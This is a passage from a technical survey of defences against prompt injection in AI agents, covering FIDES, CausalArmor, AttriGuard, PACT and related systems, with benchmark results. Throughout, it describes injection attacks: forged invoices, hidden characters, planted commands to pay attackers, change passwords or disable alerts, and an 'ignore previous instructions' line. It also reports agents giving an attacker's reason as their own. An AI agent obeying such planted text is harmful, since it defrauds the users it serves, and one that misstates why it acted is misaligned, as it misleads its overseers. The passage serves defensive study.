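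Travel is the exception, as the basic planner, even with checks, did better there than FIDES. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. So the basic planner could read reviews freely, while FIDES had to work through variables.

The completion rates are also partly due to luck. A planner that could not read its variables still finished some tasks that should have required reading them. It picked a highly rated hotel without seeing any ratings, and it identified a New Year's gift because only one transaction had taken place on 1 January.

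### Fewer questions for the user

When an action is blocked, the agent can ask the user to approve it and then continue the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier comparisons were unfair because the protected agent never asked for help, while the unprotected agent acted freely. In practice, companies usually make an unprotected agent ask before most consequential actions. With labels, an agent can skip asking about actions already known to comply with policy.

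Kolluri and colleagues count the questions in the tasks an agent completes, and measure how many tasks it completes within a budget of k questions each. If vᵢ is the number of questions in task i, and there are n tasks, then

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

Prudentia is a version of FIDES that gives its model the label on its context and the policy for each tool. Before Prudentia opens a variable, it has to write down why it needs to and which calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, and endorsement relabels them as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. If the agent will only report what it reads, it can open the variable without asking, because there is no later action to protect.

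The table gives the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, where the basic agent asks before every consequential call.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no questions | Tasks completed with unlimited questions | Questions in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed as many tasks without asking any questions as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. This is much better than the 23-point loss in the original FIDES tests, but those tests used different models and a different comparison. Planning around the rules seems to require a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5 percent of tasks without asking questions, compared with 50.3 percent for FIDES, and it asked three times as many questions as FIDES did.

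Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Injections diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted Prudentia, which asked the user no questions. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never needed to read what strangers had written.

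Kolluri and colleagues counted questions in runs without attacks and assumed that a user would stop any harmful action that an injection proposed, so these figures don't include wrong answers. Fewer questions may well lead to better answers, since Anthropic's testers missed more dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. But a user has more to check when endorsing content than when approving an action. If the landlord approves a payment of 4,200 euros to the account ending in 0958, she can at least see what will happen. If she endorses the email because the bill looks right, every instruction in it becomes trusted, including any written in characters she can't see, like those in the invoices that Sublime Security found. The agent could then turn off her payment alerts without asking her again. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of safer prompts to future work.

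Prudentia also uses far more text. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost rose from 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels to 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. On office tasks, it rose from 1.0 to 3.9 cents. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs, which are negligible for a sizeable payment. Prudentia also takes more turns, which may matter more to a user who is waiting. With o4-mini, it averaged 7.9 turns per banking task, compared with 2.6 for the basic agent with labels.

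### Where the approach stands

Developers can now use parts of this outside the laboratory. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers who turn it on get labels, hidden variables, a quarantined model and policy checks, and can choose whether a violation blocks the call or leads to a request for approval.

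GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for information-flow control, which users have to turn on. It keeps one label for the whole context and applies policies to selected GitHub tools. It is meant to stop an attack in which a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. Once an agent has read both the issue and the private repository, its context is untrusted and private, so it may not post a public comment. An agent that works only in public repositories is not interrupted. As of June, Microsoft reported that the feature did not yet cover all tools or any other company's servers.

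The labels are coarse. GitHub's server labels everything from a public repository public and untrusted, and everything from a private repository private and trusted. These labels are easy to compute, but people also paste customers' emails and outside code into private repositories, and an instruction hidden in that text would count as trusted.

To use finer labels with another company's tools, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft has published a gateway that does this for some of its own mail and chat tools. It also plans to propose adding labels to the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to its article, the next steps for these products also include field-by-field labels, enforced answer formats, and planners that take the policies into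 account.

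## Can rerunning the agent show what caused an action?

Information-flow control can block a payment because the agent has read an untrusted email, even if the email had no effect on the payment. A counterfactual rerun tests whether the email influenced the payment. Software goes back to the step where the agent proposed the payment, removes or weakens the email, and runs the step again. If the agent still proposes the payment, it didn't need the email to do so. If it doesn't, the email probably contributed to the original proposal.

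Rerunning the agent without the email can distinguish the landlord's two runs, even though the calls are identical. If she ordered the payment to Norvell Roofing herself, her order remains after the software removes the email, so the agent will probably still pay. If she asked only for a summary of her mail, nothing else in the context requests a payment, so the agent probably won't pay. NeuroTaint only predicts the result of such a test, but a live system can run it.

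### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

Asking the agent why it wants to pay would take less computation than rerunning it, but an agent that has followed an injection may give the attacker's reason as its own. The fake library page that Zscaler found said that a licence key would fix an error, and an agent that believed this would give it as the reason for paying. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a compromised model can make up a justification after the fact, and so considers self-explanation unsafe as a check.

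The reasoning an agent writes before it acts can also omit what drives the action. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking run in which injected text told the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and decided that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It had not mentioned a password or the injected text. It then changed the password, and did so again in all four reruns from that halfway point. Monitors that read this first half of the reasoning put the chance of an attack near zero, even though the researchers had told them the injected instruction.

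### A score for each input

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each input supports an action by removing one input at a time, a method known as leave-one-out attribution. Let Y be the proposed action, C the agent's whole context, and X one input, such as the user's request or a tool result. The support that X gives to Y is

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

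Suppose the landlord asked only for a summary, and the agent proposes to pay the forged bill. The probability of this action is 0.8 with everything present, 0.6 without her request and 0.02 without the email. In natural logarithms,

support from the request = ln(0.8 / 0.6) ≈ 0.29

support from the email = ln(0.8 / 0.02) ≈ 3.69

The email made the payment 40 times as likely, while her request made it only a third more likely. In the honest run, the probability might be 0.9 with everything present, 0.001 without her order, and 0.85 without an email that the agent also read. The order would then score 6.80 and the email 0.06.

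CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the action, because long actions otherwise tend to have larger scores. It flags an outside text S if

Δ_S / |Y| > Δ_U / |Y| − τ

where U is the user's request, |Y| is the length of the action and τ is a margin that the developer chooses. The default margin is 0. Dividing both scores by the same length doesn't change which is larger, so the length matters only with a different margin. Raising τ makes CausalArmor flag more texts.

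CausalArmor computes these scores only for risky calls, such as those that send or write something. Companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal the probabilities, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. It processes the full context and every shortened version in one batch to save time. But the scores measure what influences the smaller model, which may differ from what influences the agent. In tests with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor stopped nearly all attacks when the model computing the scores had more than 12 billion parameters, and missed more attacks when it was smaller.

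When CausalArmor flags a text, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. CausalArmor also replaces the agent's reasoning after reading that text with a placeholder before the agent chooses again, because that reasoning can still lead the agent to follow the removed instructions. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked the agent to follow a notice from the landlord, which raised the rent. An attacker had inserted a claim in the same file that the notice was only a preview and that the agent had to make a transfer to see the rest. The rewriting model removed this claim, but the agent had already concluded that it must make the transfer, and it later did. When its reasoning was hidden, the agent went back to updating the rent. Across the AgentDojo tests, leaving the reasoning in place raised the attack success rate from 0.29 to 1.75 percent.

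With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 32.5 percent of cases without a defence and 0.6 percent with CausalArmor. Without attacks, CausalArmor reduced the share of tasks completed from 89 to 82 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 93 to 87 percent with Gemini 3 Pro, but raised it slightly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tasks took 22 to 30 percent longer. On DoomArena, where an attacking model reads the conversation and writes injections to suit it, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 89 to 4 percent. The attacking model did not tune its injections against the attribution scores.

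Removing one input at a time can fail when two inputs carry the same message. Suppose the forger sends his bill twice. The probability of the payment is 0.8 with both emails, 0.75 with only one, and 0.02 with neither. Each email gets a score of only ln(0.8 / 0.75) ≈ 0.06, which is less than the request's 0.29, so CausalArmor lets the payment through. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several texts. They think this is hard in practice, because in the multi-step attacks they studied, one piece of text was decisive at the moment of the harmful call. They suggest that future work score groups of inputs together.

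### Weakening outside text instead of removing it

Removing an email also removes the facts in it. Suppose the landlord orders the payment herself, but the agent has to look up the invoice number in an email. Without that email, the agent can't know the number, so it has almost no chance of making the exact same call. The email then gets a high score even though she asked for the payment.

AttriGuard, the system that He and colleagues built, tries to keep the facts and weaken only the language that steers the agent. The ideal measure for a call c would be

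CE(c) = log p(c) − log p⁰(c)

where p is the probability of the call in the actual context and p⁰ is its probability when outside text still informs the agent but no longer directs it. Nobody can construct that second context exactly, and AttriGuard is meant to work with commercial models that don't reveal probabilities. It approximates the measure by rewriting the outside text and checking whether the agent still makes the call:

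1. AttriGuard holds the proposed call and makes a copy of the run. The copy contains the user's request and all the agent's earlier actions, word for word, but has weakened versions of the tool results.
2. It has the agent choose its next action from this copy, without executing anything.
3. If the proposed call survives, AttriGuard executes it. If not, it gives the agent an empty result with a warning about injection, and the agent carries on with the user's task.

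He and colleagues make the rerun follow the original history because an agent that starts again from the beginning may take a different route for harmless reasons. For instance, it might open two emails in the opposite order. These differences build up, and after several steps the two runs may make different calls for reasons unrelated to an attack.

A language model does the rewriting, at one of three levels. Each level includes the changes from the levels before it.

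| Level | What the rewriting adds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns structured data into sentences | {"amount": 100, "to": "X"} | "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X." |
| 2 | Turns commands into reports | "You should send the report" | "The text states that the report should be sent." |
| 3 | Weakens claims that an action is necessary | "Payment to A is required to complete this task" | "The text claims that payment to A is relevant to the task." |

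The test allows for small differences between runs, since an agent may word a message differently each time. A call fails if the rerun contains no call to the same tool. It passes if the rerun contains a call to that tool with the same arguments, ignoring differences in format. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call is still consistent with the user's task. The model receives the request, the proposed call and the alternatives from the rerun, but not the email.

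In the landlord's fraudulent run, the weakened email says only that its text asks for a payment. An agent that has to summarise the mail should mention this and pay nobody, so the original payment call fails the test. In the honest run, AttriGuard does not change the landlord's order, so the payment should pass.

The agent could instead always work from the weakened text, which would avoid the second run. He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 mini. The agent completed 61.8 percent of tasks without an attack, compared with 70.6 percent under the normal design, because rewriting loses details the agent needs. In the same experiment, 12.2 percent of attacks succeeded at level 1, and none succeeded at levels 2 and 3. Requiring identical arguments also stopped every attack, but reduced the share of completed tasks to 64.7 percent.

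### AttriGuard's results and exclusions

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard at level 2 on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They report that none of four fixed attacks succeeded, and that AttriGuard lowered the share of tasks completed by about 3 percent on average when there was no attack. On AgentDojo, Gemini completed more tasks with AttriGuard than without it, but Llama's completion rate fell by about 20 percent on the travel tasks. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and Llama often chose different calls in the rerun even when there was no attack.

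AttriGuard roughly doubles the tokens the agent uses. With Llama, input rose from about 22,800 to 45,400 tokens per task. With Gemini, it rose by only 7 percent, because the unprotected agent had used extra tokens carrying out the attacker's instructions. These counts exclude the models that rewrite text and judge whether an action survives the rerun. With those models included, tasks took nearly three times as long.

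The researchers also let an automated attacker tune its text against AttriGuard. The attacker had information on how AttriGuard worked and which calls the defence had blocked, and it had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. Against level 3, it succeeded in 6.6 percent of cases with Gemini and 9.8 percent with Llama. These are four and six cases, so the true rate for Gemini could plausibly be from 2 to 16 percent. Still, the same attacker succeeded in 82 percent of cases against MELON, an earlier defence that reruns the agent with the user's request hidden. Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't increase the attacker's success against AttriGuard.

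All the successful attacks were meant to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker eventually dropped the command and merely mentioned that the site had more information. An agent looking for information may reasonably follow such a hint, so the visit could pass as part of the task and the call survived the rewriting.

Two kinds of attack fall outside AttriGuard's goals. The first is an attack that needs no tool call, like the phishing message that researchers planted in Bunq's banking assistant. In the second, the user has let outside content fully determine the action or argument that the attacker wants to control, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that the attacker can edit. For these reasons, He and colleagues removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases.

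The second exclusion doesn't cover every request that depends on outside text. Suppose a user tells the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page's language can determine which of them gets the email, but an attacker who wants the agent to email Carol still has to steer it beyond what the user allowed, so AttriGuard should catch the attack. However, "Pay the invoice in my inbox" seems to fall under the exclusion, because a forged invoice needs no commands that AttriGuard could weaken.

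### Other ways to test for influence

Other systems change different parts of the input or use different evidence to find the influential text. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent after each tool result. It is unrelated to the similarly named Agent-Sentry, which learns patterns from earlier runs. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) masks passages when the agent chooses an unexpected tool. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) finds influential passages without a rerun and applies written rules to them.

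| System | What it changes | When it tests | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Removes one input at a time | Before a risky call | Support scores |
| AttriGuard | Weakens all outside text | Before every call | Survival of the call |
| AgentSentry | Replaces the request, removes suspected instructions, or both | After each tool result, before the next action | Which reruns reproduce the call |
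| ActGuard | Masks one passage at a time | Before a call | A model that reads the suspect passages |
| AgentWatcher | Nothing | Before an action | A model that applies rules to the influential passages |

AgentSentry compares up to four versions of the same step, each pairing either the real request or a fixed probe with either the original outside text or a cleaned copy. The probe has the model report whether any outside text contains instructions for the agent, quote them, and name the action they call for. AgentSentry makes the cleaned copy by removing the quoted words. Its main alarm goes off if, with those words removed, the agent no longer proposes the same call under the real request and the probe no longer finds the action. It also looks for trends over three successive tool results, in case the outside text's influence builds up slowly.

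In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a calendar entry told the agent to read the user's mail and forward it to an attacker. The probe found this instruction at once, but the agent's next two actions were looking up a contact and creating the event the user had asked for. The agent still proposed both actions when AgentSentry removed the instruction, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent then proposed reading the unread mail, but not when the instruction was removed, so AgentSentry blocked that action and the agent finished creating the event.

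Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, and AgentSentry wrongly intervened in 2 to 5 of 97 harmless tasks. The harmless tasks took 2.2 times as long and used 2.5 times as many tokens as they did without a defence. In a smaller test of attacks aimed at the system's weak points, 19 succeeded without a defence and 2 succeeded against AgentSentry. Those 2 supplied a false recipient as an ordinary contact detail instead of giving an instruction. Like AttriGuard, AgentSentry can remove commands but can't determine whether a plausible fact is true.

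In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues retested the earlier systems and got much worse results than the developers had reported. AttriGuard wrongly intervened in 21 to 26 percent of harmless tasks, and between 1.5 and 7.3 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. CausalArmor wrongly intervened in 45 to 66 percent of harmless tasks, and 12 to 13 percent of attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues have a competing system, and they used different agent models than the developers did. They also seem to have kept the cases that AttriGuard's developers excluded, which could account for some of the successful attacks but not for the false alarms. The next section covers an independent audit of influence scores that used matched cases.

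ActGuard has the agent predict at each step which tools it is likely to use next. If it then picks a tool f outside that set, ActGuard compares f with g, the most likely tool in the set. It masks a passage s and calculates

Δ(s) = (1/|f|) log [P(f | all) / P(f | all without s)] − (1/|g|) log [P(g | all) / P(g | all without s)]

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the tools' names in tokens. Suppose that masking the forged bill lowers the probability of the payment tool from 0.8 to 0.02 and raises that of the mail-reading tool from 0.1 to 0.9. If both names are one token long, the score is 3.69 + 2.20 = 5.89. The comparison gives the bill credit both for promoting the payment and for suppressing what the agent would otherwise have done. ActGuard also groups near-identical passages before scoring them, which should help when a forger sends the same bill twice.

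If the score is positive, ActGuard has a language model decide whether the passage contains an injection, rather than blocking the call. If so, ActGuard masks it, has the agent choose again and checks the new action. If the agent picks an expected tool, ActGuard instead searches earlier tool results for the source of the call's arguments. Without this search, attack success in a set of everyday tasks rose from 3 to 24.5 percent. On the full AgentDyn benchmark, which has longer tasks and legitimate instructions from third parties, Wang and colleagues reduced attack success with DeepSeek V4 Flash from 51 to 2 percent, but each task took about twice as long.

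AgentWatcher estimates influence from attention weights, which measure how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the action. This takes only one pass through a model, but a passage can receive a lot of attention without changing the decision. AgentWatcher therefore uses the weights only to choose a few short passages. A second model checks them for an injection, using the request, the action and a list of rules that a developer can edit. In AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the success rates of two attacks from 22 percent each to 1 percent or less, while the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 73 to 71 percent.

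The rules can account for what the user has delegated. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest that instructions in an email from Alice need not count as an injection if the user asked the agent to read that email. This rule would avoid false alarms, but it is safe only if the email really came from Alice.

### Tracing an action after the event

An investigator who already knows that a payment was fraudulent can use similar methods to find the text responsible. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the record of a run to a model one part at a time, where each part is a message, a tool result or a piece of the agent's own output. After each part, they calculate the probability of the final action a. The gain from part i is

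gᵢ = log P(a | parts 1 to i) − log P(a | parts 1 to i − 1)

If the forged email raises the probability of the payment from 0.0001 to 0.8, its gain is about 9. When the same bill appears twice, the first copy gets most of the credit. Removing one copy at a time would give hardly any credit to either. If the agent wrote "I will now pay Norvell" after reading the bill, that sentence may also have a large gain, even though it only passes on the email's influence.

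Within the most influential parts, Qian and colleagues score each sentence s by adding two quantities. One is how much the log-probability of the action drops when they remove the sentence. The other is how well the sentence supports the action alone, compared with the full text. The full-text term cancels in the sum, leaving

score(s) = log P(a | s alone) − log P(a | everything except s)

They tried this on eight runs they had constructed with Llama 3.1 70B. In one, an email told the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send out the user's address. The method picked out the email, and then the sentence containing that command. The method can also explain mistakes that involve no attacker. In another example, a customer asked about a late delivery and the agent issued a refund because its memory contained praise for earlier refunds.

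The top-ranked sentence matched the human annotators' choice 94 percent of the time. But the annotators marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the action, and they may have been wrong. Eight constructed runs are also too few to show how well the method would work on a company's records.

### When the agent decides

Most agents now reason at length between reading an email and acting on it. To find out when they decide to follow an injection, Jia and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment when the agent had just read the injected text. They then let it continue from there several times. Let p(s) be the share of continuations from situation s in which the agent obeyed the injection, and ȳ the share over all situations. The part of the variation already fixed at the time of reading is

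V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

V is 1 if the agent always obeys in half the situations and never in the other half. It is 0 if the agent obeys half the time in every situation, because whether it obeys then depends entirely on what happens after reading.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 with reasoning turned off and 0.62 with it on. A substantial part of the decision moved into the reasoning, but most of the variation in the model's behaviour was still fixed at reading. The paper's conclusion that reasoning agents decide while they reason, not when they read, is therefore too strong. In the banking tasks, 66 percent of the variation was fixed at reading, 78 percent after the first 30 percent of the reasoning, and 87 percent after 70 percent.

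The timing depends on the model and the attack. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking, V was only 0.43 without reasoning and 0.25 with it. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning made the largest difference when the injection was disguised as a message from the user. When the injection included an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, V stayed at 0.88 even with reasoning. Reasoning also does not always help the agent resist attacks. It reduced the share of attacks that Qwen3-8B followed from 42 to 32 percent, but raised the share for Gemini from 62 to 80 percent.

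A test that runs as soon as the email arrives can therefore miss a decision the agent has yet to make. It is better to test the proposed call after the agent has finished reasoning, as CausalArmor and AttriGuard do. Jia and colleagues found that a strong model judging the actual calls was almost always right, but they note that this leaves no time to intervene. This need not be a problem for a payment, because software can hold the call until the test is done. To get an earlier warning, Jia and colleagues ran the agent forward several times from a point partway through its reasoning and had GPT-5 judge the resulting calls. This worked nearly as well as the reasoning up to that point allowed, but calls with side effects have to run in a copy of the environment.

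Variation between runs also makes a single rerun unreliable. When an agent ran twice from the same situation with reasoning on, it made the same choice about whether to obey the injection in only 65 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the model and tasks. If an agent would make a legitimate call in 80 percent of runs, a single rerun will fail to reproduce it 20 percent of the time, even if the email has no influence. AttriGuard would then raise a false alarm unless the rerun contained a similar call. Running the step several times with the original text and several times with the weakened text would separate the email's effect from chance, but would take more model calls.

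Reruns can also miss an attack if the agent adopted the attacker's goal at an earlier step. AttriGuard repeats the agent's earlier output word for word. If that output includes a plan to pay the forged bill, the plan remains after AttriGuard weakens the email, and the agent may still pay. Leave-one-out scores have the same problem, because removing the email doesn't remove the plan. Zhang and colleagues tested 96 long tasks in which injected text could take effect many steps after the agent read it. The attacks succeeded 71 times against AttriGuard, 37 times against CausalArmor and 11 times against AgentSentry.

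## Is an action unauthorised whenever outside text shaped it?

Reruns and support scores measure how much outside text influenced an action, but users often want it to have influence. Suppose the landlord tells her agent, "Pay Norvell Roofing the 4,200 euros we agreed", and the agent looks up the account number in her bank's list of payees. The list has a very large influence on the payment, but the landlord chose the payee, and the list only supplied the account number needed to pay it.

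### Influence and the right to choose

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who tells an agent to transfer money to Alice.

| Source of the account number | Who gets the money | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Alice | Yes |
| A legitimate tool result | Alice | Yes |
| Text that an attacker planted in a tool result | Mallory | No |

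If a user asks an agent to pay Alice but leaves out her account number, the agent may look it up. The account number then comes from a tool result, but the user's authority still covers the payment. If a tool result instead leads the agent to pay Mallory, the payment is outside that authority. A monitor that checks only whether a tool result drove the payment can't distinguish the two cases.

Authority also has to be determined separately for each part of a call. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has an out-of-date address in its context when it sends an email. The old address is irrelevant to whether to send the email, but it competes with the correct address for the recipient argument. In the study, changing whether a statement came from an authorised source, while keeping its wording and position the same, altered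 the models' actions in 5.4 percent of cases where the statement competed with the right answer and 1.7 percent of cases where it supported that answer. The models' actions depended partly on authority, but unauthorised statements could still affect them.

Outside text can steer a decision even when it contains no instruction. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gave five models the same passages, either as the user's documents or as tool responses. Labelling them as tool responses changed how some models responded but did not reliably remove the passages' influence. The paper recommends asking whether outside material changes a decision for reasons the task permits. A landlord whose agent is choosing between two roofers wants reviews of their work to influence the choice, but presumably not the number of times a web page repeats one firm's name. Either could produce a high influence score.

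### Moving one value from the request to a tool

Ahad and colleagues first checked that harmless tasks depend on tools in this way. They found 29 consequential decisions in 25 ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's text had more influence than the tools' text in 75 percent of decisions where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in about 17 percent of those where the agent had to look it up.

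These tasks differed in many other respects, so the researchers built 24 matched cases in which only the source of a value needed for the action changed. Each case involved sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event or adding someone to a Slack workspace. The user's request contained the value in one version, and a legitimate tool returned it in the other. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect stayed the same.

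The score they audited is CausalArmor's, which is the request's support for an action minus the outside text's, divided by the action's length:

m = (Δ_U − Δ_S) / |Y|

A lower m looks more like an attack, and the default threshold is 0. Ahad and colleagues couldn't get the code, so they reconstructed the score from the published formula. On AgentDojo, 3.4 percent of attacks succeeded with their reconstruction, compared with the 0.6 percent CausalArmor's developers had reported with the same agent model. The audit is therefore better evidence about the formula than about the developers' system.

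Moving the value to a tool result lowered m in all 24 cases, whether Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 12B calculated the score. With Llama, support from the request fell by 0.43 on average and support from the tool rose by 0.75, so m fell by 1.18. With Gemma, m fell by 1.01. The score measured influence correctly, since the influence had moved to the tool result. But at the default threshold, this harmless change turned an approval into a flag in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, and it never turned a flag into an approval.

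The researchers then replaced the authorised action with an unauthorised one that used the same tool, such as paying Mallory. On average, the unauthorised action looked more like an attack than the authorised action with the looked-up value, so the score contains some information about authority. But the harmless move shifted the score further than the change in authorisation did, by an average of 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. The harmless move had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma.

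Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At the default threshold, the Llama score flagged 36 of 48 unauthorised actions and 30 of 48 authorised ones. A threshold low enough to avoid all false alarms caught only 12 of the 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

Ahad and colleagues wrote the unauthorised actions that the scoring models evaluated, so the agents did not choose them. They also constructed the cases to isolate the source of one value. The results don't show how often a company's agents would run into this problem.

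### From a score to a blocked payment

Wrongly flagging text doesn't necessarily stop a payment. CausalArmor rewrites the flagged text but should keep Alice's account number, so the agent can still pay her. In a separate test of the reconstruction, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered this rewriting, which took about 2.4 seconds on average. The test measured the extra work but did not establish that it caused any task to fail.

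AgentWatcher, which has a model apply written rules to influential passages, did much better on the matched cases when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the outside text contained a conflicting instruction, it flagged all 24 unauthorised actions and all 24 authorised ones. This is partly because AgentWatcher's model checks whether the text contains an injection, not whether the action is authorised. If an email tells the agent to pay Mallory but the agent correctly pays Alice, the email still contains an injection, so the version that Ahad and colleagues tested cancels the payment to Alice and removes earlier tool results from the agent's history. In a separate test with 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16 percent to zero but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 60 to 28 percent.

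AttriGuard, which reruns the agent with weakened outside text, blocked 47.1 percent of authorised calls and 36.3 percent of unauthorised ones, in 240 trials of each. The rate for unauthorised calls was 10.8 points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 36.3 points lower to 14.6 points higher. The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks authorised calls more often, but it also provides no evidence that it blocks unauthorised calls more often.

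The two stages of AttriGuard's test help to explain this. A call passes automatically if the rerun reproduces it exactly; otherwise, a language model reviews it. The model blocked 85 percent of the unauthorised calls it reviewed and 66 percent of the authorised ones. But 138 of the 240 unauthorised calls passed automatically, compared with 70 of the authorised calls, so the model had fewer chances to block them.

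AttriGuard looked much better when Ahad and colleagues let agents carry on after a block. They ran 14 ordinary tasks five times each, with and without AttriGuard, in each of three settings: no added text, text that agreed with the user, and text that conflicted with the user. With conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard (24.3 percent) and 2 of 70 with it (2.9 percent). The authorised outcome rose from 38 to 47 runs, though this increase could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would prevent more authorised outcomes when the text conflicted, but the result went the other way.

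What the agent does after a block therefore matters. With conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked 9 authorised calls, and the user got the authorised result in none of those runs. Authorised outcomes also fell in the other settings, from 41 to 35 runs with no added text and from 60 to 52 with agreeing text.

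The live test also revealed a fault in the version of AttriGuard that the researchers used. After a blocked call returned an empty result to the agent, AttriGuard could skip its check on the next batch of calls. It skipped the check on 18 of 168 consequential calls, and 2 of those 18 produced the unauthorised outcome, so the fault may explain both remaining failures. A small patch restored the check.

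### PACT: a different rule for each argument

A monitor can avoid some of these false alarms by checking which argument the outside text supplied. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A monitor that blocks any call containing web text would block this task, while one that allows web text anywhere in the call would also let text on the page redirect the email to an attacker.

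Their system, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), assigns a role to each tool argument. The role determines how trusted the source of the argument's value must be.

| Role | Example | Default requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, account or web address | The user or a more trusted source |
| Command | Shell command | The user or a trusted system source, depending on the tool |
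| Credential | Password | A trusted system source |
| Content | Body of a message | Any source |
| Selector | Identifier or search filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Option to overwrite a file | A cautious default |

PACT ranks trusted system values highest, followed by the user's values, the results of internal tools, and outside text. If the agent combines two values v₁ and v₂, the trust τ of the result is

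τ(v₁ combined with v₂) = min(τ(v₁), τ(v₂))

The result also keeps a list of all its sources, and a tool can forbid particular sources for particular arguments. If the agent summarises a web page in one step and copies the summary into a configuration file in the next, PACT can still block the copy because it came from the web. In a test, PACT stopped only 80 percent of attacks when it no longer tracked sources across steps. Without roles, it still stopped every attack but completed only 40 percent of the harmless tasks.

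When Fan and colleagues supplied the correct roles and sources, PACT judged all 17 of their main test scenarios correctly. Their rebuilt version of FIDES, Microsoft's information-flow system, wrongly blocked 3 of 9 harmless actions and missed 5 of 8 attacks. The paper attributes these errors to FIDES making one decision for the whole call, although FIDES as Microsoft describes it can also check arguments separately. The result therefore shows the advantage of argument-level rules, but it doesn't show that FIDES can't express them.

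Fan and colleagues also ran PACT on AgentDojo, where software had to infer the roles and sources. With the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38 to 46 percent of tasks. CaMeL, an earlier system that keeps outside data away from the model that plans actions, also stopped every attack but completed only 29 to 31 percent. Without a defence, the agents completed 46 to 60 percent. The security result is weaker than it sounds because each model faced only 27 attacks, and at most 3 of them succeeded without a defence.

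On 20 real tools, the software inferred the right role for 87.1 percent of arguments and the right provenance for 77.4 percent of values. Some mistakes matter more than others. In simulation, PACT still stopped 88 percent of attacks when half the roles were wrong at random, but only 40 percent when it treated every target as content.

PACT doesn't fully solve the problem of Alice's account number. It classifies an account as a target, so by default the number has to come from the user or a more trusted source. A looked-up number is less trusted than the user, so PACT would block the payment. The developer can prevent this by naming a trusted procedure that certifies the value. For the landlord, this could be the bank's register of payees, which would certify that the account ending in 7731 belongs to Norvell Roofing. The certificate would apply only to the check that had failed and only to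 arguments with a specified role. Someone still has to decide which lookups to trust, because a forger who can edit the register could get a false account certified.

PACT also doesn't protect against every unauthorised action. If an email leads the agent to turn off payment alerts, the call has no arguments for PACT to check. Fan and colleagues exclude attacks on the choice of tool from PACT's scope, along with harmful text in arguments that may legitimately contain outside content.

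### AttnLocate: ranking the source of the instruction

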